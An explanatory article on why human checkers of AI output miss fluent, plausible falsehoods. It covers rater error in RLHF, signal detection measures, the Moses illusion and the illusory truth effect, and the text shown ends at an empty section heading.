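# How fluent and plausible falsehoods get past human checking of AI output

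## What a checker of AI output does, and how missed errors are counted

In human checking of AI output, a person decides whether something an AI system produced is correct, or good enough to use. This person, called a checker here, may be a student reading a chatbot's answer, a radiologist going over a draft report, or a contractor scoring replies for a company that trains models. Checkers miss some kinds of errors far more than others. Two properties of a false statement matter a great deal here. Its plausibility is how well it fits what the reader already believes about the subject. Its processing fluency is how easy it feels to read and understand, whether or not it is true. Language models are trained to produce likely text, so their mistakes tend to read as smoothly as their correct statements.

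### Who does the checking

Users are the largest group, and Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some idea of how often they check. The company ran automated classifiers over 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. It counted users visibly checking a fact in 8.7% of them and questioning the model's reasoning in 15.8%. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations that produced something finished, such as a document or a piece of code. These figures leave out whatever people looked up in another window or tested against their own memory, and many conversations contain no fact worth checking, so 8.7% probably understates how often users check facts that are worth checking.

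Self-reported click-through rates are higher. In the Reuters Institute's survey chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is roughly four in ten, if people describe their habits accurately. Clicking is also an imprecise measure of checking, because about half of those who click through said they wanted more detail.

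Professional reviewers check AI output as part of their job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool that highlights suspect regions, and who can overrule the tool. Software engineers who review AI-written code are in a similar position but have much more to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite company statements that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the leading open-source AI projects they analysed, code output had risen and human review comments per line had fallen.

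Raters judge output so that a developer can improve the model that produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes crowd workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who choose between outputs, evaluate safety and test the model adversarially.

Verdicts like these enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. The developer first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare several of the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*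 (2026) explains two newer variants. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on the preferences directly, while constitutional AI replaces human comparisons with the model's own critiques against written principles. Developers can also use AI models as raters, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. When the comparisons do come from people, a rater who prefers a fluent falsehood to a clumsy truth adds a training example that marks the falsehood as better.

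One wrongly rated example does little harm. But when many raters err in the same direction, their mistakes don't cancel out, and the model learns the pattern. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this systematic human error and lists sources including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The institute assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish, and that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. It wants to know how to train such a model to produce good outputs when raters will sometimes prefer bad ones.

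Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) describe it as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. The methods try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having a person check the parts of a task separately, work with an AI assistant, or judge a debate between two strong models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such methods may be necessary, since choosing better judges and designing clearer interfaces will probably not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. Much of this research is about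 producing training signals. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

### Four steps, and how a falsehood passes each

For example, a chatbot might write in a short biography of Marie Curie that she won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine. Her second prize was in chemistry. To keep this error out of the final text, a checker has to notice the claim, judge whether it is true, look it up if they can't tell from memory, and decide what to do about it.

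Noticing means registering that "medicine" could be wrong. A reader who only wants Curie's dates, or who takes away the gist that she won two scientific Nobels, won't notice the error. In the Moses illusion, a well-known demonstration of the same lapse, people answer a question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it should be Noah. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on cues the overseer can access, detect and interpret. The Curie sentence contains no such cue, because the word "medicine" doesn't look odd and the only evidence against it is in the reader's memory or in another document.

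Errors missed at the judging step are false claims that the checker considers but believes. People judge partly by what they remember and partly by whether a statement feels right, and that feeling can have causes unrelated to truth. For example, a statement seems truer to people who have come across it before, which is called the illusory truth effect.

A checker who finds a claim convincing has no reason to look it up, and one who does look it up can still miss the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two such failures in its formal model. A check may itself pass a false claim, or a person may carry out a check incorrectly. For example, searching for "Marie Curie two Nobel Prizes" may confirm the number but could not catch the error. Reading a full biography could, but the checker might misread the line about 1911.

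Finally, the checker decides whether to accept the output. A checker who has doubts may still accept it because the deadline is close, the doubt is faint, or changing the text is somebody else's job. Gaube and colleagues include authority and willingness among the things an overseer needs in order to act, and they warn about productivity targets that reward accepting AI output quickly. A checker can also make the opposite error and reject a true claim.

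### Three causes of a miss

If the Curie sentence gets past the checker, the checker may not have known what the second prize was for. Or they may have known, and would have answered "chemistry" if asked, but did not use that knowledge while reading. Psychologists call this knowledge neglect. The checker may also have looked it up and been wrongly reassured.

The remedy for a missed error depends on why the checker missed it. A checker who lacks the relevant fact needs a source or a colleague who knows the subject, and reading more carefully will not help. A checker who knows the fact but neglects to use it needs to read differently. A checker who made the effort but was wrongly reassured needs a check that can expose the error.

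A log of the pages a checker opened shows whether they looked anything up, but it can't separate ignorance from neglect. In both cases, the checker read the sentence, opened nothing and accepted it. Neither the log nor the verdict shows whether the checker knew the right answer. Finding that out requires a knowledge check, a separate question about the fact that the error contradicts, such as "For which two sciences did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?" A person who accepts "medicine" in the biography but answers "physics and chemistry" had the knowledge and did not use it. This method can be wrong, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a checker who has just read the false sentence may repeat it.

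### Catch rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

The catch rate is the share of false claims that a checker rejects. The miss rate is the share of false claims that the checker fails to reject, so the two add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the checker rejects. Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a checker who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

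Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a face is familiar. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, each item produces an inner signal whose strength varies randomly around an average. For a checker, the signal is a sense that the claim is wrong. False claims produce a stronger signal on average, but the bell curves for true and false claims overlap, so some true claims seem more suspicious than some false ones. The checker sets a threshold and rejects any claim whose signal exceeds it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the framework to people who oversee AI because it separates how well they detect errors from how inclined they are to report them.

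Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A checker who catches 84% of false claims and wrongly rejects 16% of true ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, and whether the checker rejects a claim doesn't depend on whether it is true.

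The criterion is the position of the threshold, in other words the checker's readiness to reject:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When the criterion is zero, the checker misses false claims at the same rate as they reject true ones. A negative criterion means the checker rejects claims readily, and a positive one means they need strong evidence before rejecting a claim. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance, the habit of accepting an AI's wrong answers, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. This is slightly too simple, because a checker with low sensitivity will also accept many wrong answers, even with a sensible criterion.

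A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z, and small reviews often produce such rates. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Five caught out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%.

### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Two checkers each review the same 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Ana catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. Ben catches 30% and wrongly rejects 5%.

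| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught, of 50 | 30 | 15 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 35 |
| True claims wrongly rejected, of 950 | 95 | about 48 |
| Overall accuracy | 88.5% | about 91.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Criterion, c | about 0.5 | about 1.1 |

Accuracy alone cannot show whether checking works. Ben lets through 35 falsehoods to Ana's 20 and is worse at telling false claims from true ones, yet his accuracy is higher. This is because accuracy counts every wrong verdict the same, and true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. Ben's lower false alarm rate means he makes 47 or 48 fewer mistakes than Ana on true claims, while his lower catch rate means he makes only 15 more on false ones. Somebody who accepted all 1,000 claims unread would be more accurate than both, at 95%.

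Ben catches fewer errors than Ana both because he is more reluctant to reject output and because his sensitivity (d′) is lower. If Ana kept her d′ of 1.5 but became more reluctant to reject, cutting her false alarms to 5%, her catch rate would fall to about 46%. Ben's lower sensitivity accounts for the rest of the gap, from 46% down to 30%. If a manager told Ben to be stricter, he would catch more errors, but with more false alarms than Ana would have at the same catch rate.

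Looking only at the catch rate is no better, because it leaves out how often a checker rejects correct output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some with errors planted to test the reviewers. Together the models caught at least 99% of the errors, with or without an account of the recommender's supposed steps. But as that account grew more detailed, one model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A human checker with that record would be just as little use, despite the high catch rate.

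How readily a checker should reject claims depends on how common falsehoods are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule. In the 1,000 claims, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the checker should reject a claim only when the evidence against it is at least 19 times as likely to come from a false claim as from a true one. If accepting a falsehood is 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth, the required ratio drops to one, and the checker should reject whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a false claim than from a true one. Someone reviewing drug doses should therefore be much more willing to reject than someone reviewing pub quiz questions, even if the two are equally good at spotting errors.

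## Why readers overlook errors that contradict what they know

A reader can know that Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in chemistry and still not notice when a text says it was in medicine. Psychologists have studied such lapses since 1981, mostly with trivia questions like "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which should say Noah. The advantage of these questions over real documents is that the experimenter knows exactly which word is wrong and can find out whether each person knew enough to catch it.

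### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, some of which contain a wrong term, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" The experimenter warns them at the start that some questions are faulty and tells them to answer those with "can't say". They can answer "don't know" if they lack the knowledge. Answering "two" to the Moses question is a miss, and answering "can't say" is a catch. When the question correctly names Noah, "two" is the right answer and "can't say" is a false alarm.

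Researchers usually test afterwards whether each person knows the relevant facts, and set aside questions about facts the person doesn't know. The remaining missed errors are cases of knowledge neglect.

Erickson and Mattson ran the first such experiments in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that people in the first experiment answered four faulty questions as if they were correct 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts. In the second, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether each was true or false. The rate fell to 26.5%. The statements put the wrong name first and didn't require people to find an answer, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In the third experiment, more people missed the error when the wrong name was closer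 in meaning to Noah, and nobody missed it when the name was an unrelated one, Nixon.

With only four questions, the percentages depend heavily on which ones the experimenters picked. Later studies with dozens of questions have all found the illusion, with miss rates from about a quarter to well over half.

### Politeness, inattention and forgetting

Experiments suggest that people miss errors rather than noticing and politely ignoring them, as they might if a friend said "Tuesday" and obviously meant Wednesday. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by giving people one of two instructions for faulty questions. In the literal task, people had to answer "can't say". In the gist task, they had to overlook the slip and answer the question as intended. If people noticed errors and then chose to ignore them, the literal task should be easier, because it skips the step of ignoring. Kamas, Reder and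 Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, report that people were instead faster and made fewer errors in the gist task. In one of the experiments, according to a table of earlier studies in Büttner's (2002) thesis, *Moses and the Ark*, they got 76% right in the gist task and 57% in the literal one.

Speckmann and Unkelbach were not fully satisfied with this comparison. It assumes that people remember and follow their instructions, and the gist task might be easier simply because it matches how people normally read. In four experiments with 914 people in total, they tried to remove any reason to be polite by making the questions multiple choice. For the Ark question, the options were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know". The correct response was always on the screen, so a person who had noticed the error could choose it and still be cooperative.

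The illusion persisted in both experiments. In the first, 98 students each saw 20 faulty questions and 20 sound ones. On average, they gave the illusory answer to 9.7 of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for only 7.9. Because people might have confused "can't say" with "don't know", the second experiment offered 200 American online workers a clearer option, "This question can't be answered in this form". They still gave the illusory answer to an average of 10.5 of the 20 faulty questions. A knowledge check showed that these workers knew the relevant fact 73% of the time. When Speckmann and Unkelbach left out the facts people didn't know, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%. They concede that people tend to avoid "none of the above" in multiple-choice tests, which may have inflated the rates somewhat. But that habit and politeness seem unlikely to account for half of the answers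 to faulty questions.

People seem to miss these errors even when they take in the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had volunteers read the questions aloud before answering, and the volunteers still missed the errors. Reder and Kusbit showed each question one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

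A failure to recall the correct fact does not seem to be the cause either. Reder and Kusbit had some people study the correct facts shortly before the test, including that Noah took the animals. Studying made them faster and helped them answer more questions, but it did not reliably help them spot errors. Büttner's table lists a miss rate of 31% for facts they had studied and 35% for facts they had not. This makes it less likely that having checkers review the subject first would fix knowledge neglect.

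### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit were left with the explanation that people only partly compare the question with what they know. On this account, the words of the question first bring to mind the story of the Ark. The reader then checks whether the question and the memory overlap enough. The animals, the pairs and the boat all fit, and Moses fits quite well because, like Noah, he is an old bearded man from the Bible with a famous story about water. The overlap passes some threshold, so the reader accepts the question and answers it. If the question names Nixon instead, the match fails because he has none of these features, and the reader looks again.

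Kamas and colleagues explain this with a network of linked concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads along the links to related ones. The words in a question share a limited supply of activation. Most of the share that goes to "Moses" still reaches the Ark story because the two have many links in common. If the question names "Nixon" instead, that share goes elsewhere, and the story may not reach the activation threshold. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) summarises Park and Reder's 2004 version of the theory, in which people make this rough comparison automatically and examine a sentence in depth only if the overlap is too small.

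Inexact matching serves memory better than exact matching would, because people rarely meet a fact in the words they learned it in, and they have to recognise friends who have had a haircut. Kamas and colleagues mention the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria's patient S., who remembered things exactly as he had met them. He had trouble recognising faces and voices on the telephone because they kept changing.

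If partial matching is right, an error should be harder to spot the more closely it resembles the truth. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), people accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one (a "strong impostor") and 16% when it was less closely related (a "weak impostor"). Similar sound may also help. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked for the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually took the question as valid, although they knew that Louis was the jazz musician. Büttner doubts that sound alone explains this, since both Armstrongs were famous Americans and "Armstrong" by itself perfectly matches the moon landing. By Büttner's figures, people responded correctly to 51% of questions when the wrong name resembled the right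 one in both sound and meaning, 70% when it was close only in meaning, and 91% when it was unrelated.

Correct details in the rest of the sentence also make an error harder to notice, because each one adds to the overlap. Reder and Cleeremans (1990) compared questions with few and many terms connected to the answer. In the literal task, the share of correct responses was 63% with few connected terms and 34% with many.

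Barton and Sanford (1993) found that context affects whether people notice such errors. They asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Everyone knows that survivors are alive, but when the accident was a plane crash, only 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% did. Burial seems to belong in the plane crash question because plane crashes bring deaths and funerals to mind, which bicycle crashes usually don't.

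### Emphasis and position

Readers are also more likely to catch an error when the sentence draws attention to it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared two ways of building the same false statement in French. One followed the pattern "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which makes the name the point of the sentence. The other followed the pattern "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark", which presents the name as given. People accepted 9.2% of the false statements with the first pattern and 34.1% with the second. Readers are therefore most likely to miss the error in the Ark sentence when the wrong name belongs to someone similar to Noah and the sentence seems to be about something else, such as the number of animals.

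Subordinate clauses can similarly hide errors. Baker and Wagner (1987) compared sentences with a false detail in the main clause to sentences with it in a subordinate clause. In one example, about bloodletting, rats replaced leeches. One version had a main clause about bloodletting removing poisons from the blood and mentioned the rats in an aside between commas. The other had the rats in the main clause and the poisons in the aside. Across all the sentences they heard, people judged 81% correctly when the false detail was in the subordinate clause and 89% when it was in the main clause. When people underlined false information in short written paragraphs, the figures were 69% and 80%.

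Simply moving a word nearer the beginning or end of a sentence seems to matter much less. Büttner varied the position of the wrong word in English and in German, where word order is freer, and found no significant effect. She did find that people missed the same error more often in a question than in a statement, which fits the drop that Erickson and Mattson saw. The reader's task with a question is to answer it rather than to check its premises.

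### Attention and vigilance

Kamas and colleagues tried several ways of making the wrong word conspicuous, which should solve the problem if people overlook what a sentence plays down. They also measured false alarms, which earlier experiments on emphasis generally had not, so they could tell whether people had become better at spotting errors or only more willing to report them.

In one experiment, people first studied facts in which one word was capitalised. It was either the word that a later question would get wrong ("NOAH" took the animals) or the answer to that question (Noah took "TWO" of each kind). The first group missed 24% of the errors and the second missed 33%. But the first group also objected more often to sound questions, and was not reliably better at telling the two kinds of question apart. In a second experiment, some people didn't have to answer the questions and only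 pressed a button to mark each one as "distorted" or "normal". They took longer than people with the usual task and still missed 38% of the errors, while the usual group answered 37% of the distorted questions as if they were sound. So searching for the answer was not what had distracted people from the errors.

Next, Kamas and colleagues capitalised the wrong word in the question, so that people read "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the Ark?" They expected the error to be easy to spot, but people still missed it 25% of the time, compared with 34% without capitals. Sensitivity improved a little. False alarms also rose, from 4% to 9% in one version of the experiment and from 4% to 6% in the other, so part of the gain came from people being more suspicious of questions in general.

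The most effective method was to have people first answer a question that brought out a difference between the two names, such as "What sea did Moses part?" They then missed 30% of the errors in the critical questions, compared with 42% for people who had first answered an unrelated question. Their sensitivity rose, but their readiness to object did not reliably change. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match features of a word's meaning more than whole words. Capital letters draw attention to everything about Moses, including all that he shares with Noah, whereas the question about the sea brings out something only Moses did. However, the experimenters knew in advance which word was wrong. A checker reading an unfamiliar draft doesn't, and would have to ask such a question about every name in it.

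### Paying people to be accurate

Perhaps people don't try hard enough because a trivia quiz has no consequences. Speckmann and Unkelbach added financial stakes in their third and fourth experiments, which together had about 600 participants. One group gained 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score earned €12 on top of the basic €4 fee. A second group played for half as much, and a third group had no money at stake. Answering "don't know" neither gained nor lost money.

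Across the two experiments, people in the unpaid condition gave an average of 8.9 illusory answers to the 20 faulty questions, and people playing for the highest stakes gave 7.8. The difference was statistically reliable in the third experiment and in the combined data, but not in the fourth experiment alone. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about €4 for each illusory answer avoided.

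This small gain came mostly from people choosing "don't know" more often when they were playing for money, which protected their winnings. The number of faulty questions they correctly rejected hardly changed, at 8.8 without incentives and 9.1 with the highest. The group averages give a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.1 in both conditions, counting "can't say" or its reworded equivalent as a rejection. A professional reviewer may have much more at stake than a student hoping for €12, so larger incentives could conceivably do more. Still, if laziness were the main cause, money should have produced more than an occasional extra "don't know".

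### More time to think

A popular theory of reasoning distinguishes fast intuition from slow deliberation. On this theory, intuition supplies the answer "two" in the Moses illusion, and only people who stop and think will notice the mistake. Beucler and colleagues tested this by collecting both a hurried and a considered answer from the same people.

In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Before each question they memorised a pattern of crosses in a small grid, which kept part of their mind busy. They then had five seconds to give the first answer that came to them. Next they rated their confidence, picked out the pattern, and saw the question again with no time limit. The researchers discarded trials in which people missed the deadline or forgot the pattern, since those people might have used the extra time or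 attention to think.

The second experiment cut the deadline to four seconds and used a harder pattern. In the third, 200 people answered one set of questions in a hurry and another at leisure, with instructions to think as deeply as possible. Some got strong impostors such as Moses, and others got weaker ones such as Goliath.

| Faulty questions answered correctly | In a hurry | With unlimited time |
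|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| Experiment 2 | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| Experiment 3, strong impostors | 13.5% | 30.1% |
| Experiment 3, weak impostors | 28.9% | 47.2% |

More time clearly helps. In the first experiment, though, people who got a faulty question wrong in a hurry corrected themselves only about one time in five, and nearly two thirds of the errors remained at the end. These people probably didn't lack general knowledge, because they got 92% of the sound questions right. Thinking longer also didn't help most people notice the error when the question about the Ark named Goliath, a much less plausible substitute for Noah than Moses is.

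Some people who answered correctly did not need the extra time. In the first experiment, people who ended with the correct answer had already given it in the hurried round 46% of the time on average. Under the harsher conditions of the second experiment, the figure was 28%. So a checker may notice an error at once or only after thinking it over. Rereading more carefully is decent advice but a weak safeguard, because most people who missed an error the first time also missed it the second time.

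### A faint sense of doubt

In their hurried answers, people in the first experiment averaged 72.1% confidence when they fell for a faulty question and 90.3% when they correctly answered a sound one. The other two experiments showed similar gaps. Beucler and colleagues take this as evidence that people partly detect the error even when they fall for it. If so, a checker could treat a feeling of doubt as a cue to look something up.

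The doubt that prompts people to check may be weakest when they most need it. It was strongest among people who went on to correct themselves. Those who stuck with the wrong answer had been only slightly less confident than people who correctly answered questions that contained no error. In the first experiment, people were also more confident in their wrong answers to the questions that fooled the most people. The third experiment showed weak signs of the same pattern, but whether the impostor was strong or weak made no reliable difference to confidence.

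Patchy knowledge may also explain part of the gap. Beucler and colleagues chose questions whose answers most people know, but they didn't check whether each participant knew them. Someone who isn't sure who built the Ark is more likely to accept Moses and also less likely to feel confident about it, so some of the doubt may not come from detecting the error. Even if all of it does, 72% is still fairly high confidence, and a checker with many other claims to review might well let such an answer go.

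### Experts in their own field

Most of these studies tested people on facts they had picked up at school or from films. Experts have seen the facts of their field many times, so we might expect them to spot a wrong one immediately. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both subjects and asked them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. The forty-niners were prospectors in the California gold rush, so they were searching for gold.

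The students were less susceptible to errors in their own subject than in the other one, but they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them. As with the capital letters in the earlier experiments, it is unlikely that the students skipped over the words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge a statement by shortcuts that usually work, without retrieving the fact itself. "Oil" passes a rough check quite easily because people do prospect for it, including in the American West.

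This makes a subject expert a better checker. An expert knows facts that a layperson would have to look up, and is also more likely to use them while reading. But experts don't always use what they know, so an expert's approval of a sentence doesn't prove that they compared each term in it with their knowledge.

### What a missed error does to memory

Missing an error can also change how a person later answers a question about the same fact. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw each question with the right term, the wrong term, or neither, as in "How many animals of each kind were taken on the Ark?" Later they answered a direct question about the fact, such as who took the animals. People gave the wrong term 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in the earlier question, 2.7% if they had seen the right term, and 3.3% if they had seen neither. For the half of the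 questions that fooled people most, the rate after seeing the wrong term was 21.5%.

People who read the neutral version, which had neither name, did about as well as people who had seen the right name, so the lack of a reminder doesn't explain the mistakes of those who had seen the wrong one. Reading the wrong name seems to have strengthened its link to the story. The effect lasted at least several minutes, and Kamas and colleagues expected it to fade with time.

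*Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) likewise found that people who failed to detect an error were more likely to use it when answering general-knowledge questions later, even if they had known the right answer beforehand. In the same experiments, people caught more errors when errors were more common. In Cantor and Marsh's study, the graduate students repeated fewer errors from their own subject than from the other one, so expertise also gives some protection against repeating errors.

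These memory effects complicate the knowledge check. Suppose a woman knows that Noah built the Ark, misses the error, and then answers "Moses" when the experimenter asks her directly. The experimenter will record that she didn't know and exclude her miss from the count of knowledge neglect. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that the usual analysis therefore probably underestimates the illusion. Asking the direct question first would avoid this contamination. It would also remind people of the fact, although Reder and Kusbit's participants missed the errors at nearly the same rate even when they had just studied the facts.

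A checker's first reading can influence a second check. Someone who has approved a biography that wrongly says Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine may be more likely to repeat the error when a colleague asks about her prizes that afternoon, and the colleague may take the answer as independent confirmation.

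## Why easy and repeated claims seem true

Even a checker who stops at the sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in medicine may decide it is right, especially if they have read it before. Psychologists have studied this illusory truth effect since 1977, mostly with trivia that few people know.

### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first showed the effect of repetition by asking people to judge plausible statements in three sessions. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives examples, including the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false statement that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Half of the statements in the second and third sessions were repeats. People rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and their ratings rose as much for false statements as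 for true ones.

Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a list of statements and usually do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes repeated statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the repeated and new statements. Experimenters usually rotate the statements so that each one is repeated for some people and new for others. The repeated statements therefore can't get higher ratings just because they were more believable to begin with.

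### How strong the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, one earlier exposure to a claim raised its truth rating by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which psychologists would call a small effect.

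The estimate includes a correction for signs of publication bias. The collection had fewer small studies with weak or negative results than expected, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result. Ye and colleagues therefore modelled how the results varied with the precision of the studies, and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. They warn that this method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. The effect is almost certainly real, but the 0.37 could be somewhat off.

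The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that many of the headline studies didn't pick items of uncertain truth, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more wary. A sentence in a chatbot's answer is probably more like the ordinary statements than the headlines. But a checker is supposed to judge whether a claim is true on first reading it, and the effect was weaker in experiments where people did so. The average may therefore overstate the effect in a careful review.

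The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true and false statements (0.46 and 0.33) or between word-for-word and reworded repetition (0.36 and 0.63), though only 16 of the 366 measurements involved rewording. A false claim that a chatbot rewords in a second paragraph may therefore seem as credible as one it repeats word for word.

### Fluency and links in memory

The usual explanation of the effect is processing fluency. Reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Other things that make a statement easier to process also make it seem truer, which fits this explanation. People rate statements in clear print as truer than comparable statements in print that is hard to read, and speech that is easy to understand has a similar advantage.

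The main alternative is the referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017. On this theory, the words of a statement point to concepts in memory, and the statement seems true if those concepts are there and fit together. Some concepts, such as "student" and "teacher", are already strongly linked. Reading that Marie Curie won a prize in medicine strengthens the link between her and medicine, so the claim fits the reader's memory better the next time. Similarly, in the Moses experiments, people who had read the wrong name were more likely to give it as an answer later. The two theories are compatible, because strongly linked concepts are probably also easier to process.

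The two explanations make different predictions about contradictions. If someone reads a statement and later reads one that denies it, the topic is already familiar, so the denial should be easy to process. If only ease mattered, the denial should seem truer than a new statement, but if the links in memory matter, it should seem less true because it contradicts what the person read before.

*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom with 89 participants. They responded faster to contradictions of statements from a list they had seen than to new statements, but rated the contradictions as less true. Fluency alone can't explain the lower ratings. However, nobody had warned the participants that the list contained falsehoods, so they may have sensibly taken it as a list of facts. A smaller experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues included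 this warning, and contradictions still seemed less true when the test followed immediately.

Mikell and Powell also tested statements that conflict only if the reader puts several facts together. One pair combined the false statement that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, a reader has to infer that Columbia was carrying astronauts and that they died. In three experiments with 1,020 people in total, reading statements like the first affected how true people found statements like the second. Mikell and Powell conclude that exposure can change what people believe, as well as how a sentence feels. If so, a falsehood on the first page of a report could make a true sentence on the fifth page look wrong to a checker.

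### How the effect grows with repetition

Hassan and Barber tested whether belief in a claim keeps growing with repetition. They showed people trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, some once and some many times. A week later, the same people rated these statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Earlier exposures | Average rating, experiment 1 | Average rating, experiment 2 |
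|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Ratings rose most when people encountered a statement for the second time, which in these experiments was when they rated it. In the second experiment, one earlier exposure added 0.62 points to the rating, and the next 26 exposures together added another 0.61. A logarithmic curve, on which each repetition adds less than the one before, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

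The experiments were small, with 51 and 57 people in the final analysis, after about two thirds of those who signed up dropped out or failed the attention checks. All of the statements were true, though the participants were unlikely to know that. Still, the overall pattern matches earlier studies that used up to nine repetitions. It suggests that if a chatbot puts a false claim in its summary and again in the main text, the second mention is enough to produce much of the effect that repetition can have on a checker.

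Repetition can also make people doubt a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who repeated one claim up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The repetition itself seemed to make the claim more believable, but readers also began to suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which made them believe it less.

### Why knowledge does not protect

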